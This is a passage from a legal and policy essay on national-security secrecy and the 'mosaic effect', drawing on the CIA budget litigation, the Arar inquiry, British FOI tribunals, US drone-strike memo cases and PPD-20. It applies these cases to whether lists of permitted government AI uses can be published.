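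Aftergood's lawyer, Martin (1999), wrote in *Plaintiff's Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Opposition to Summary Judgment* that John Pike, an analyst at the federation, had tried to do what Tenet feared. Pike used the 1997 and 1998 totals to look for the hidden money in the published budget, and he could not find it. The CIA had given the court a hypothetical intelligence budget by Pike as an example of the guesswork that a published total would help to refine. Martin also noted that the chairman of the House Intelligence Committee had publicly called the 1999 increase sharp, so foreign governments already knew the direction of the change. She suspected that the CIA wanted to avoid a public debate about the increase.

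The CIA's *Reply in Support of Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* partly conceded Pike's point. It accepted that a single total would not by itself let anyone reconstruct a complex budget, but argued that foreign governments would read it alongside everything else they knew, and that a third consecutive year would show them more of a trend. The agency also argued that the more the government published about how much it spent, the less it could safely say about what the money bought, and that lawmakers had chosen to say more about the programs. This was probably the CIA's best argument, because officials were discussing their priorities in open hearings and it gave a reason for hiding a number that looked harmless.

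### The 1999 ruling

Judge Thomas Hogan of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for the CIA on 12 November 1999. In his *Memorandum Opinion*, he deferred to Tenet's conclusion that a third year would provide "too much trend information". He had read two secret declarations as well as the public one, so he may have seen better evidence than outsiders had. But, as is usual in Exemption 1 cases, he did not require proof that disclosure would cause harm.

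Hogan gave little weight to the evidence against the prediction. He treated the two earlier releases as a sign that Tenet judged each year carefully, not that the totals were harmless. He set aside the commission's recommendation because its members were private citizens with no power to classify anything, and because they had never considered the 1999 figures. On the claim that analysts could find the hidden money, he wrote that Aftergood had provided "no conclusive evidence of its implausibility". Few requesters could provide such evidence, because the CIA was withholding the facts that would settle the question.

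Aftergood kept suing for other years' budget figures. Pacifici (2005), in *Court Orders CIA to Disclose 1963 Budget to FOIA Advocate*, reported the first court order requiring the CIA to release budget information, which was by then more than forty years old. Outsiders could already estimate the current total fairly closely. Lewis (2005), in *$44 B Intelligence Budget*, recalled using scraps of public information in late 2004 to put it at about $41 billion. The next year a senior intelligence official mentioned at a conference in San Antonio that it was $44 billion.

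### Annual publication since 2007

Congress settled the matter in 2007, following a recommendation of the commission that investigated the September 11 attacks. It required the Director of National Intelligence, who had taken over Tenet's role as head of the intelligence agencies, to publish the total appropriated for the National Intelligence Program within 30 days of the end of each fiscal year. That program covers the CIA and most other national-level intelligence work. The Pentagon also publishes the total for a separate Military Intelligence Program, which pays for intelligence that supports military operations.

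The first figure for the national intelligence program released under the law was $43.5 billion, for fiscal 2007. By fiscal 2025 it had risen to $73.3 billion, according to *DNI Releases Appropriated Budget Figure For 2025 National Intelligence Program* (2025), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). Including the military program, the total for that year was $101.1 billion. The military appropriation for fiscal 2026 was $30.9 billion, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Releases $30.9 Billion Fiscal Year 2026 Military Intelligence Program* (2026).

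Tenet had released the 1998 total partly because it had barely changed. The yearly figures in ODNI's *U.S. Intelligence Community Budget* have usually changed much more than that. These are some of them for the national program, with the percentages calculated from the rounded totals:

| Fiscal year | Appropriated | Change from the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | $47.5 billion | +9.2% |
| 2013 | $49.0 billion | −9.1% |
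| 2015 | $50.3 billion | −0.4% |
| 2018 | $59.4 billion | +8.8% |
| 2023 | $71.7 billion | +9.1% |
| 2025 | $73.3 billion | −4.2% |

Since 2007, only fiscal 2015 had a change as small as the one Tenet considered safe. The drop in 2013 also shows how a trend can mislead. Congress had appropriated $52.7 billion, and automatic spending cuts known as sequestration then removed $3.7 billion. By Tenet's reasoning, a foreign government would conclude from the drop that Congress thought American intelligence was more than adequate.

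Congress has since required publication of the President's request too, and the first one came out in February 2011. Foreign analysts can now subtract the request from the appropriation, which is what Tenet warned about.

Earlier opponents of disclosure had worried less about the number itself than about the further disclosures that would follow. The Federation of American Scientists quoted George Carver, a former senior CIA official, who expected the process to intensify "with each successive year". The government later published the budget requests and the military totals, but it has refused to disclose more. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that the law does not require the director to disclose anything beyond the total.

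### Has publication caused harm?

No official finding or scholarly study appears to have identified any harm from releasing the totals. The Federation of American Scientists (1999) said that the first two releases had done no damage, though it was a party to the lawsuit and had no access to secret assessments. The Department of War also said, in its *Fiscal Year 2027 Military Intelligence Program Budget Request*, that releasing its own total "does not jeopardize any classified activities". Air & Space Forces Magazine quoted the same sentence about the 2010 figure, so it may be standard wording rather than the result of a new review each year.

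The absence of reported harm is weak evidence that the totals were harmless. If a foreign service had used them to redirect its spying, American officials might never have noticed, or would probably have classified the discovery if they had. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of hearing no reports of harm was 95% if the totals were harmless and 85% if they were harmful. Hearing no reports would then raise someone's confidence that the totals were harmless from 50% to only about 53%.

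The conduct of people who can see secret assessments is better evidence. Members of the congressional intelligence committees can ask in closed session whether the totals have helped an adversary, and Congress responded to the first few years of publication by requiring more disclosure. The law lets the President waive or postpone a disclosure by telling those committees that it would damage national security. Even so, ODNI's table lists a national appropriation for every year from 2007 to 2025.

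This makes serious harm unlikely, but officials might tolerate some minor damage for public accountability, or because stopping would be embarrassing. Tenet had predicted only modest damage, classifying the 1999 figures as Confidential, the lowest of the three levels. The 1999 total may also have been unusually revealing when combined with that year's press reports, as he claimed, while later totals may not have been.

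### The 2013 leak

In August 2013 the *Washington Post* published parts of the intelligence agencies' secret budget request for that year, which Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, had leaked. The government had already disclosed the total of $52.6 billion. The leak added the breakdown, including $14.7 billion for the CIA and $10.8 billion for the NSA. The documents also described what the agencies were trying to learn and where their knowledge was poor. The newspaper printed only summary tables and charts because sensitive details appeared throughout the rest.

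Tenet had written that nothing reflected a country's collection priorities better than its spending on particular activities. The leaked breakdown gave adversaries some of that information, which the published total had not done. The *Post* also reported that the CIA's share was far larger than outsiders had estimated. The government had published six annual totals by then, and they had evidently not enabled independent analysts to work out the budget of even the best-known agency. A foreign service with good spies might have made a better estimate, but probably because of what the spies had learned rather than the published totals.

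### When a new entry says more than the list

Foreign readers do follow the changes, as Tenet expected. In April 2026 the Pentagon requested $50 billion for military intelligence in fiscal 2027. The next day, Malay Mail (2026) carried a report from Russia's state news agency that this was a 49% increase. But a change in a total does not show its cause. The Center Square's *Military spy budget surges 49%, details secret* complained that taxpayers could not tell what had driven the increase, and neither could Russian readers of the announcement.

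Changes would be easier to see in a list of what a government's AI may do than in a budget total. In a total, cuts to one program can cancel out increases to another, but a new line on a list stays visible whatever happens to the other lines. If a company published eight categories one year and nine the next, anyone could see which one was new.

The new category might also be better evidence of a secret program than the original eight. The first eight may be a standard bundle, but a permission added later suggests that somebody needed more than those eight allowed and asked for it. The date could narrow down who asked, especially if the company had announced a contract with an agency a month earlier.

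A publisher could obscure exactly when a permission changed by updating the list on a fixed date each year. It could also use categories broad enough that most new permissions wouldn't need a new line, but the public would then miss those changes too.

Stopping publication would not solve the problem, because readers can learn something from a missing entry in a series. Tenet said he released the 1998 total partly because it had hardly changed. When he then withheld the 1999 total, a foreign intelligence service could have guessed that it had changed more, even if no newspaper had reported an increase.

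## The Arar inquiry and courts that weigh the public interest

American judges cannot weigh the public interest in Exemption 1 cases, but judges in Canada and Britain often can. One of the fullest examples comes from the Arar inquiry in Canada.

American officials arrested Maher Arar, a Canadian citizen, on 26 September 2002 while he was changing planes in New York. They held him for 12 days and then sent him against his will to Syria, where he was born. Syrian officials tortured him and imprisoned him for nearly a year. None of the three countries charged him with a crime. He returned to Canada in October 2003, and the following February the Canadian government appointed a judge, Dennis O'Connor, to investigate what its own officials had done.

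O'Connor heard the secret evidence in closed hearings. He appointed an independent lawyer to argue against the government's secrecy claims, and took advice from Reid Morden, a former director of the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS). By the time the report came out in September 2006, the inquiry and the government had settled their disagreements over all but about 1,500 words, roughly 0.5% of the text. The government removed those words and asked the Federal Court to keep them secret.

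### The test under section 38

Section 38 of the Canada Evidence Act covers sensitive information that might come out in a legal proceeding, such as a trial or a public inquiry. People who simply want to see a government file use a different law, the Access to Information Act. Under section 38 the judge decides directly whether the information may come out, instead of reviewing an official's decision. As the act stood in 2007, the judge asked three questions, which an appeal court had clarified in a 2003 case called *Ribic*:

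1. Is the information relevant? The party seeking disclosure must show that it is, but the threshold is low.
2. Would disclosure injure international relations, national defence or national security? The Attorney General must prove that it would.
3. Does the public interest in disclosure outweigh the public interest in secrecy? The burden returns to the party seeking disclosure.

If the Attorney General fails at the second step, the judge may release the information without weighing the public interest. At the third step, the judge can release all of it, part of it or a summary, and attach conditions that limit the damage.

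At the second step, the government must show that injury is probable, because the act uses the word "would" rather than "could". However, judges must give officials' assessments considerable weight and accept them if they are reasonable and have a factual basis.

### Mosaic claims in *Khawaja* and *Arar*

Two judges applied this test to mosaic claims in 2007. The first case, *Attorney General of Canada v. Mohammad Momin Khawaja*, concerned a man facing trial over a plot to commit terrorist acts in Britain. Prosecutors had given his lawyers nearly 99,000 pages, and the Attorney General wanted to withhold information on about 1,700 of them. Justice Mosley of the Federal Court accepted that an informed reader might fit a fact that looks innocuous into a larger picture, but he held that this mosaic effect alone will usually not justify withholding the fact. The government must give some further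 reason for keeping that particular fact secret.

Mosley explained that it is difficult for a judge to read information as an informed reader would. He therefore asked the government for more justification, whereas American judges in *Halkin* and the detainee-names case had deferred to the government because of much the same difficulty.

The documents gave Mosley grounds for suspicion. Several contained a table of sources that police had periodically checked for information, and officials had blacked out CSIS's name in it. Anyone would expect the police to consult CSIS in a terrorism case, and the agency had already acknowledged its interest in Khawaja. The government's witnesses could not satisfactorily explain how revealing the name would harm national security. Mosley wrote that "those holding the black pens" seemed to assume that every reference to CSIS had to be removed.

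Eleven weeks later Justice Noël adopted the same rule for the Arar report. In the Federal Court's *Attorney General of Canada v. Commission of Inquiry* (2007), he wrote that merely alleging a mosaic effect "is not sufficient" and that the claim needs a basis in the particular file. He also held that the government cannot keep information secret mainly to spare itself embarrassment.

### What Noël released

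Noël applied these principles in a secret judgment, and a redacted version appeared two years later as the Federal Court's *Attorney General of Canada v. Commission of Inquiry* (2009). He sorted the disputed passages into eight groups. Some concerned Ahmad El-Maati and Abdullah Almalki, two other men whom Syria had imprisoned and tortured.

| Subject | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| El-Maati's confession in Syria, which Canadian police used in warrant applications | Released | The government had not proved injury, and his account of torture was public |
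| The CIA's and FBI's interest in the Canadian investigation | Released | Already public |
| American agencies' opinions of Arar and requests for information | Mostly withheld | The agencies had shared them in confidence |
| What CSIS knew and concluded about Arar | Withheld, except for the fact of its interest | Informed readers could draw inferences |
| CSIS's interest in El-Maati and Almalki | Withheld | Official confirmation reveals more than speculation |
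| A Canadian police request for more information from Syria | Released | The report already revealed more |
| Syria's opinion of Arar | Released | The public interest outweighed the injury |
| CSIS officials' remarks about the American practice of sending prisoners abroad for questioning | Released | The practice was known worldwide |

At the last minute, the government's lawyers argued that releasing all of the CIA and FBI passages at once would be injurious. Noël answered that if the passages did no harm individually, then "taken together, they should not" either.

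This is wrong as a general rule, as the 27 answers sought in *Halkin* show. But Noël also had a better reason. The passages all indicated that the American agencies were working with Canadian ones on this investigation, which the public already knew. The report mentioned the FBI 354 times and the CIA 24 times. The government had also released a briefing note saying that both agencies had asked Canadian police for help in building a case against Arar. An adversary would learn very little from further references to this relationship.

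Noël accepted the mosaic argument for CSIS's information about Arar, reasoning that an informed reader could learn from the details "how much or how little" the agency knew. He used some of the information in his judgment to illustrate the mosaic effect, but those examples are blacked out in the public version, so outsiders cannot tell whether they were convincing.

The third step of the test changed the result for only one of the eight groups. That group covered Syrian officials' remark to the Canadians that they regarded Arar as more of a nuisance than a major case. Noël found that publishing the remark would in principle cause injury, because Syria had shared it in confidence. He released it anyway because of the strong public interest in knowing about the torture of detainees and Canadian agencies' dealings with a country that practiced it. For the other released groups, he found no injury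 and added that the public interest would have prevailed even if there had been some.

Weighing the public interest also helped the government. O'Connor had written that his report omitted no essential details, and Noël repeatedly cited this as a reason to withhold passages. That was a fair inference, but it meant that O'Connor had weakened his case for restoring the passages by writing a report that was clear without them.

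The American passages show how hard it is to test a prediction of harm. Under the third-party rule, an intelligence agency does not disclose information it receives from a foreign partner without the partner's consent. Canada depends heavily on such partners. In *Khawaja*, a police officer swore in an affidavit that the force received 75 times as much information as it provided. Noël concluded that publishing the CIA's opinion of Arar would injure relations with the United States, but he wrote of the practical consequences, "Maybe nothing will come of it". In effect, he treated the breach of confidence itself as the injury, and a breach is much easier to prove than a future loss of intelligence.

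### Later Canadian cases

The Attorney General appealed the *Khawaja* ruling, and the Federal Court of Appeal gave judgment in *Le procureur général du Canada c. Mohammad Momin Khawaja* (2007). Mosley still had doubts about mosaic claims the following April. The government made one in *Khadr v. Canada (Attorney General)* (2008), a Federal Court case about a man the United States wanted Canada to extradite, and Mosley saw some logic in the idea but warned against taking it to an extreme.

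Courts still use the three-step test and still give officials' predictions "considerable weight". A later case, summarized in Canadian Lawyer's *Canada (Attorney General) v. Al Jabri*, raised the question of whether section 38 can cover national security information that a private individual created and held. A similar question could arise about a list that an AI company wrote itself.

### Two exemptions in Britain

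Britain's Freedom of Information Act requires weighing the public interest for some exemptions but not others. Section 23 exempts information that came from or relates to listed security bodies, such as MI5, the domestic intelligence agency. As the First-tier Tribunal's *Cole v Information Commissioner & Anor* (2024) sets out, this exemption is absolute, so the public interest is irrelevant once it applies.

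Section 24 covers other information that must stay secret to safeguard national security. A public body may rely on it only if the public interest in maintaining the exemption outweighs the public interest in disclosure. If the two are equal, the body should release the information, whereas under section 38 in Canada it would stay secret. The British act requires a similar comparison when a public body refuses to say whether it holds a record, according to a 2026 tribunal decision published by Open Court Data.

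People who request information may not know which exemption they face. In *FCDO v Information Commissioner, Williams and Others (Sections 23 and 24)* (2021), the Upper Tribunal allowed the Foreign Office to cite both sections as alternatives even though only one applied, which hides whether a security body was involved. This is itself a mosaic precaution, because departments that cited section 23 only when it applied would, over many refusals, reveal where MI5 and the other agencies had been active. But the requester then has to argue about the public interest without knowing whether the public interest counts. In January 2023, the Ministry of Defence cited both sections to the campaign group Drone Wars and stopped releasing statistics on armed drone missions that it had provided since 2010.

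Even the absolute exemption in section 23 has limits. After a British drone strike killed two British citizens in Syria in 2015, campaigners asked for the government's legal advice. The case concerned whether policy decisions can be separated from intelligence and operational details. Rights and Security International's *Upper tribunal rejects the uk government's blanket national security claim* reports that the judges narrowed the exemption. They still refused to order the government to release the advice.

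### MI5's carbon emissions

A request for MI5's carbon emissions led to a direct ruling on a mosaic argument. The request fell under the Environmental Information Regulations, a parallel set of rules that applies a public interest test to national security and has no absolute exemption for security bodies. A tribunal could therefore weigh the public interest in information about MI5 itself.

An agency's emissions figures can reveal how much electricity it uses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agency reports 2,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from its electricity, and that the national grid emits 0.2 kilograms per kilowatt-hour. The agency must have used about 10 million kilowatt-hours. If the figure doubled the next year, a foreign analyst might suspect a new data center and could look for one in planning records. Travel and vehicle emissions would allow similar estimates. The legal blog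 Information Rights and Wrongs describes evidence of this general kind, about what a reader could deduce from the raw data with simple calculations.

The requester, Helen Cross, argued that MI5 had shown no direct link between disclosure and harm, and that other departments had released similar data safely. The public interest in disclosure was substantial, and Cornerstone Barristers' *Information Tribunal considers tensions between national security and climate change* notes that the judges recognized the need for urgent action on climate change. But according to Solicitors Journal's *Tribunal dismisses appeal on MI5's carbon emissions disclosure*, the tribunal found MI5's account of the risks credible, particularly the mosaic effect, and dismissed Cross's appeal.

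Cross's comparison with other departments was weak because a foreign intelligence service would care much more about MI5's buildings and vehicles than about those of an ordinary ministry. Her complaint about the missing link was stronger, but the tribunal considered some of MI5's submissions in closed session, where she could not answer them.

The requester won another case under the same regulations. A man compiling an inventory of England's chalk streams asked a water company for a list of boreholes, including their licence numbers, and the company claimed the numbers were sensitive. Solicitors Journal's *First-tier Tribunal allows environmental information appeal against Affinity Water's national security claims* reports that in 2025 the tribunal held that the national security exemption did not cover the numbers at all. The company lost on the question of harm, as the government did with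 most of the passages that Noël released.

Judges can also support openness about rules while protecting records of what happened. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian casualties, asked for British assessments of a 2018 drone strike in Syria that killed a civilian. The government refused, and the information regulator, ICO (2022), weighed the public interest and upheld the refusal on grounds of defence and international relations. A tribunal later dismissed the group's appeal. But Airwars' *Secrecy around UK military civilian harm 'risks undermining public confidence'* says the judges criticized the government for having no published procedure on civilian harm.

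### Weighing an official prediction

A judge who weighs the public interest has to compare the value of disclosure with the expected harm, which is the probability of harm multiplied by its severity. Suppose that publishing a record has a value of 8 and the harm would have a severity of 50 on the same scale. If officials put the probability of harm at 20%, the expected harm is 10 and the record stays secret. If the true probability is 5%, the expected harm is 2.5 and the record should be published. Neither country's law requires such numbers, but in this example a judge who cannot check the officials' estimate will reach the wrong answer even if she weighs the two sides carefully.

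A court's power to weigh the public interest against the likely harm matters most when the harm is modest and the public interest is strong, as with Syria's opinion of Arar. It does little to correct an exaggerated prediction of harm. To correct one, a judge needs to hear from someone who has seen the secret evidence and has a reason to challenge it.

The Arar case was unusual because the commission's lawyers had access to the whole secret record and argued against the government in the closed hearings, where Morden's evidence supported them. Noël said that hearing both sides could help him decide. Arar and his lawyers could not attend those hearings, and Khawaja's lawyers were also absent when the government presented its secret evidence against disclosure.

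## The US rules for drone strikes

American judges cannot weigh the public interest under Exemption 1, but they can order the government to release a record it could otherwise keep secret if it has officially acknowledged the same information in public. Much of the recent law on official acknowledgment comes from lawsuits in which the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the *New York Times* sought records about whom the United States could kill in drone strikes and under what conditions. Those rules are permissions, so they resemble a category list more closely than the detainees' names or the budget total did.

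### Refusing to confirm or deny

In January 2010 the ACLU asked the CIA for records about using drones to kill particular people. The CIA would neither confirm nor deny that it had any. Lawyers call this a Glomar response, after the *Hughes Glomar Explorer*, a ship built to recover a sunken Soviet submarine. In the 1970s the CIA gave the same answer to a request about the ship.

In a Glomar response, an agency refuses to confirm or deny that records exist, whereas in an ordinary refusal it acknowledges that they do. A Glomar response works only if the agency gives the same answer whether or not it has records. If the agency said "no records" whenever that was true, requesters could infer from any refusal to answer that records exist.

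The CIA argued that admitting it had records on drone strikes would reveal that it carried out the strikes or at least took an interest in them, and that either fact was secret. By the time the appeals court in Washington ruled, President Obama had discussed the strikes on a live internet forum, and his counterterrorism adviser, John Brennan, had defended them in a speech. Leon Panetta, while CIA director, had called them "the only game in town" for disrupting al Qaeda's leadership.

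None of these statements clearly said that the CIA operated the drones, but they didn't need to, according to Garland (2013) in *American Civil Liberties Union v. Central Intelligence Agency*. The ACLU had asked about drones operated by anyone, so if the CIA admitted it had records, it would show only that it was interested in drone strikes. It was implausible that an intelligence agency had no such interest. The admission would also have told a foreign government very little, because the CIA would have kept files on drone strikes whether it or the military carried them out. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1.

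The ruling did not give the ACLU the records. Garland sent the case back so that the CIA could describe what it held and argue for withholding it. He left open a "no number, no list" response, in which an agency admits that it has records but refuses to count or describe them. In *ACLU v. CIA* (2015), in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, the agency acknowledged twelve legal memoranda and thousands of intelligence documents but released only a redacted version of one Justice Department paper. Courthouse News reported that the judge would not compel the agency to release more.

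### The memorandum on killing Anwar al-Awlaki

Requesters did better in New York, where they sought a particular document. In September 2011 a US drone strike in Yemen killed Anwar al-Awlaki, an American citizen whom the government considered an al Qaeda leader. The year before, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), which advises the executive branch on what the law permits, had written a 41-page memorandum about the planned killing. The *New York Times* and the ACLU sued to obtain it.

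To decide whether the government had officially acknowledged classified information, courts usually apply a three-part test:

1. The information requested must be as specific as the information already released.
2. It must match that information.
3. The earlier release must have been an official and documented disclosure.

The third part is why a leak doesn't normally count, however widely newspapers report it.

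Officials had given several speeches about the legality of killing terrorism suspects. In a 2012 speech, Attorney General Eric Holder set out three conditions for killing a US citizen who was a senior al Qaeda leader: he must pose an imminent threat, capturing him must not be feasible, and the operation must comply with the law of war. The trial judge called Holder's speech "a sort of road map" of the government's decision-making, but held that none of the speeches revealed the detailed legal analysis.

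After her ruling, someone leaked a 16-page Justice Department "White Paper" on killing citizens abroad, and the department then officially released it, which changed the result on appeal. In *The New York Times Company v. United States* (2014), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, compared the White Paper with the memorandum and found their legal analysis nearly parallel. The memorandum also discussed a statute on conspiracy to kill people abroad, which the White Paper left out, but the judges thought this added nothing to the risk. Brennan had also testified that OLC advice "establishes the legal boundaries within which we can operate". The government could no longer claim that the reasoning was secret.

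The court therefore read the second part of the test, the matching requirement, loosely. The judges observed that a requester would have little reason to want information identical to what was already public. They also traced the requirement back through the cases that other courts had cited for it and found that the original case did not mention it. They kept the test but warned against applying it rigidly. The court in Washington is not bound by that reading, so it might apply a stricter one.

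The court ordered the release of only the legal analysis. It withheld the opening part of the memorandum, which contained intelligence about al-Awlaki and described how agencies would carry out the operation. It also removed some references to the Yemeni government. But it did not let the government hide the country where the strike happened or the CIA's role, because officials had already revealed both.

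Panetta had revealed much of the CIA's role himself. In 2010 he told a television interviewer that "we" were engaged in the most aggressive operations in the CIA's history. After he became defense secretary, he told sailors that he had far more weapons than he'd had at the CIA, "although the Predators [armed drones] aren't bad".

The government also made a mosaic argument about the number of documents OLC held. It said that an enemy might prepare for attack if the number was large and relax if it was small. The judges found this persuasive and kept every entry after number 271 on OLC's index secret. The argument seems weak for this index, because 103 of the entries they discussed were drafts of the al-Awlaki memorandum. A foreign analyst who used the total to estimate how many operations the United States was planning might have been misled by the number of times its lawyers revised their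 work.

### The memoranda that stayed secret

The appeals court left OLC's other memoranda for the trial judge to examine. The case returned the next year, and in *New York Times Co. v. United States Department of Justice*, Newman (2015) upheld the decision to release only one of the eleven documents at issue. That document was a redacted version of another on the list.

The most useful comparison with the al-Awlaki memorandum is a 2002 OLC document about the executive order that governs US intelligence activities. Part of it covered a topic that officials discussed in public, but not until eight years later. Newman found that the document concerned different actions and legal standards. If similarity were enough to end a document's protection, he wrote, officials would have to consider numerous old documents and then "measure their public words very carefully."

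In the same case, the government made a mosaic claim about text that it agreed contained nothing classified. The trial judge wanted to publish three paragraphs of her opinion that used a hypothetical employment contract to discuss when a client gives up the confidentiality of legal advice. The government argued that readers could infer from them the nationality of someone it had considered as a target. Newman answered that no reader could do this, since the rest of the discussion was blacked out. He still ordered the removal of 16 words, to guard against "even the remote possibility" of that inference.

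### The rules presidents have published

Besides legal opinions about particular strikes, presidents have issued general rules for strikes outside conventional war zones. Three sets have become public, each with some passages blacked out:

| Rules | Signed | Text released | Who approved strikes | Protection for civilians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obama's Presidential Policy Guidance | May 2013 | August 2016 | Senior officials in Washington, and the President in some cases | "Near certainty" that no civilians would be hurt |
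| Trump's Principles, Standards, and Procedures | October 2017 | Spring 2021 | Commanders, within plans approved in advance | The same standard, with exceptions allowed |
| Biden's Presidential Policy Memorandum | October 2022 | Mid-2023 | The President had to approve adding a person to the target list | "Near certainty" again |

The Obama administration published a summary of its rules the day after the President signed them. The summary included the standard for protecting civilians and a requirement that the target pose a "continuing, imminent threat" to Americans. The text the government released three years later, during another ACLU lawsuit, mainly added the procedure: which officials reviewed a proposal, what they had to consider, and how an agency could ask for an exception. The operational plans for particular countries remained secret.

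The summary published limits, which are usually riskier to reveal than permissions. A militant who knew that American forces needed near certainty that no civilians would be harmed had a reason to stay close to civilians. The administration evidently decided that informing the public was worth the risk. Militants could also have worked out for themselves that a crowd offered some protection, so the summary may not have changed their behavior much.

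The Trump administration would not confirm that its replacement rules existed. The ACLU and the *New York Times* sued, and the government's position failed because the Pentagon had mentioned the new rules in a published report on an October 2017 ambush in Niger that killed four American soldiers. The ACLU (2020) argued that this was an official and documented disclosure. Ramos (2020), in *American Civil Liberties Union et al v. Department of Defense et al*, agreed that the report had made the secrecy claim illogical and implausible. The Biden administration released the text the following year, after suspending the rules.

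Comparing the three texts shows how control over strikes moved from Washington to commanders in the field and then partly back. The 2017 text also shows that Trump had dropped the requirement of a continuing, imminent threat, so lower-ranking militants had become possible targets. But newspapers had reported the main changes in September 2017, before the rules were signed. Militants could also see for themselves whether strikes became more frequent, so by 2021 the text added little to what they knew.

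According to the *New York Times*, Biden officials who reviewed the country plans found that some required only "reasonable certainty" that civilian men would not be hurt, while keeping the stricter standard for women and children. The published rules said that exceptions were possible but did not reveal this one. A government can publish a general rule and keep secret the exceptions that matter most to an adversary, but the public may then think the rule is stricter than it is.

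The second Trump administration relaxed the rules again in early 2025, according to press reports, and does not appear to have published the new ones.

### What publishing a category concedes in court

These lawsuits give officials a reason to resist publishing category lists even when adversaries would learn nothing from them. Once an agency publishes a category, requesters can argue that the agency has given up its right to withhold the details of that category. An official who expects to lose that argument might prefer to publish nothing.

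The government is making a similar argument in a current case. Since September 2025 American forces have attacked boats that the government says were carrying drugs, and the ACLU and other groups want the OLC memorandum on the legality of the strikes. In a sworn statement to the court, Ryan Watzel, a lawyer at OLC, distinguished between explaining a decision publicly and revealing the confidential advice behind it (*Declaration of Ryan Watzel*, 2026). He wrote that if the government lost its legal privileges merely by explaining a decision, this would discourage the executive branch from explaining its actions in future.

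In 2014, the appeals court in New York had rejected a related warning that agencies would stop asking OLC for advice if its reasoning were released. The judges replied that OLC would still have clients. Watzel's prediction is more plausible, because an official can easily cancel a speech but still needs legal advice. Newman's 2015 opinion shows that judges also take this incentive seriously.

The drone rulings suggest that publishing only a category of permitted use would make the details slightly harder to keep secret. If the Pentagon published a list that included "offensive cyber assistance", it would struggle to refuse to confirm or deny that it had records about that permission. It might have to search for them and justify withholding them, which takes time and could reveal some details. But the ACLU overcame such a refusal by the CIA in 2013 and still received only one redacted paper.

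The detailed rule within the category would be harder to obtain. A rule about attacking one make of industrial controller is much more specific than the category name "offensive cyber assistance", so a requester would probably fail the first part of the acknowledgment test. Holder's three conditions were more detailed than a category name, and the appeals court did not decide whether his and the other speeches would have been enough without the White Paper.

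A longer explanation would carry more legal risk. If the Pentagon also published a 16-page paper on how it interpreted the permission, it might have to release the parts of a secret memorandum that contain the same reasoning. An agency therefore has an incentive to keep its list short and explain little, even if a fuller explanation would be harmless and more useful to the public. A list that lawyers had checked might still concede less than an official speaking freely, as Panetta did.

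It also matters who publishes the list. Courts do not normally treat a disclosure by one agency, or even by Congress, as an acknowledgment by another agency, although a statement by the President can bind the CIA. A company is outside the government, so terms it published itself, as OpenAI has done with parts of its Pentagon contract, would probably not count as an official acknowledgment unless the government confirmed them. The company's list could still make a later secrecy claim less plausible by adding to what adversaries already know.

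The boat-strike case shows how much officials can say about a document without having to release it. Many officials have referred to the memorandum publicly, and the ACLU's *FOIA Case Seeking the Trump Administration's Legal Justification for Deadly Boat Strikes* reports that members of Congress and their staffs were able to read it in November 2025. In a letter to the judge, the U.S. government (2026) argued that officials' answers to questions from Congress carry less weight than statements they volunteer. If courts accepted that distinction, an agency would concede more by publishing a list on its own initiative than by giving the same facts in answer to questions at a hearing.

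In September 2026 Judge Paul Engelmayer ruled that the Pentagon had treated the memorandum as its effective law and policy, which defeated two of the three privileges the government claimed. The third protects confidential communications with the President and his advisers. In *Opinion & Order*, issued the following month, Engelmayer (2026) explained that the government could lose this privilege too if it had circulated the memorandum beyond the President's inner circle for other purposes. He refused to withdraw his order for a list of everyone who had seen the memorandum, though the government could submit the list to him privately. Kalmbacher (2026) reported in *ACLU says Trump admin 'abrogated' all its own excuses for withholding OLC* that the ACLU was still arguing for the memorandum's release in late November.

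## Government disclosures about offensive cyber operations

Of all the permitted uses of government AI, officials would probably most want to keep help with cyberattacks off a public list. But the American and British governments have both said a good deal in public about their offensive cyber operations, which disrupt, damage or manipulate someone else's systems. The details each government withheld are some guide to what it thought an adversary could use.

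### A secret directive and its public summary

President Obama signed Presidential Policy Directive 20 (PPD-20) in October 2012. It set out when American agencies could act inside foreign computer networks and whose approval they needed. The *Washington Post* soon reported that the directive existed, and EPIC asked the NSA for the text under FOIA. According to EPIC (2012), the NSA refused because the directive was a confidential presidential communication and because it was classified. The first reason depends on who wrote a document and for whom, so it would apply even if the contents were harmless.

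EPIC was already suing for an earlier directive, NSPD-54, which President Bush had signed in 2008. All but one paragraph of it was unclassified, according to Public Citizen's *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Agency*. A federal court still ruled in 2013 that FOIA did not cover the directive. The NSA released it in June 2014, while EPIC was appealing. The litigation had lasted nearly five years, according to EPIC's *Presidential Directives on Cybersecurity*. If a president put a category list in a directive, the government might be able to withhold the list for years without claiming that its release would help an adversary.

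The White House published some talking points from PPD-20 in January 2013. One said that the United States would "undertake the least action necessary to mitigate threats" and would prefer network defense and law enforcement. On 7 June the Guardian published the entire directive, which Edward Snowden had leaked. The newspaper's report, reprinted by Common Dreams (2013), noted that the talking points omitted the expansion of offensive capabilities and an order to draw up a list of potential targets.

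The talking points were also misleading about the limits, since someone who had read only them could easily have thought that the preference for network defense and law enforcement covered both offensive and defensive operations. The directive itself, the White House's *U.S. Cyber Operations Policy*, listed that preference among the rules for defensive operations, which respond to attacks and imminent threats. Its test for choosing offensive targets was looser. Agencies were to look for places where an operation offered "a favorable balance of effectiveness and risk" compared with other instruments of national power.

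### Where the drafters of PPD-20 drew the line

Each paragraph of a classified American document carries its own marking, so the leaked text shows what its drafters thought they could safely reveal.

| Part of the directive | Marking |
|---|---|
| The heading "Offensive Cyber Effects Operations" | Unclassified |
| The definition of a "cyber effect" | Unclassified |
| The definition of an offensive cyber effects operation | Confidential |
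| The requirement that cyber operations be consistent with the Constitution | Confidential |
| The rules on asking foreign countries for consent | Secret |
| The order to identify potential targets | Top Secret |

The government classified the category's definition but not its name. The definition was not hard to guess. It covered operations intended to cause cyber effects outside the government's own networks, except those meant for defense or intelligence collection.

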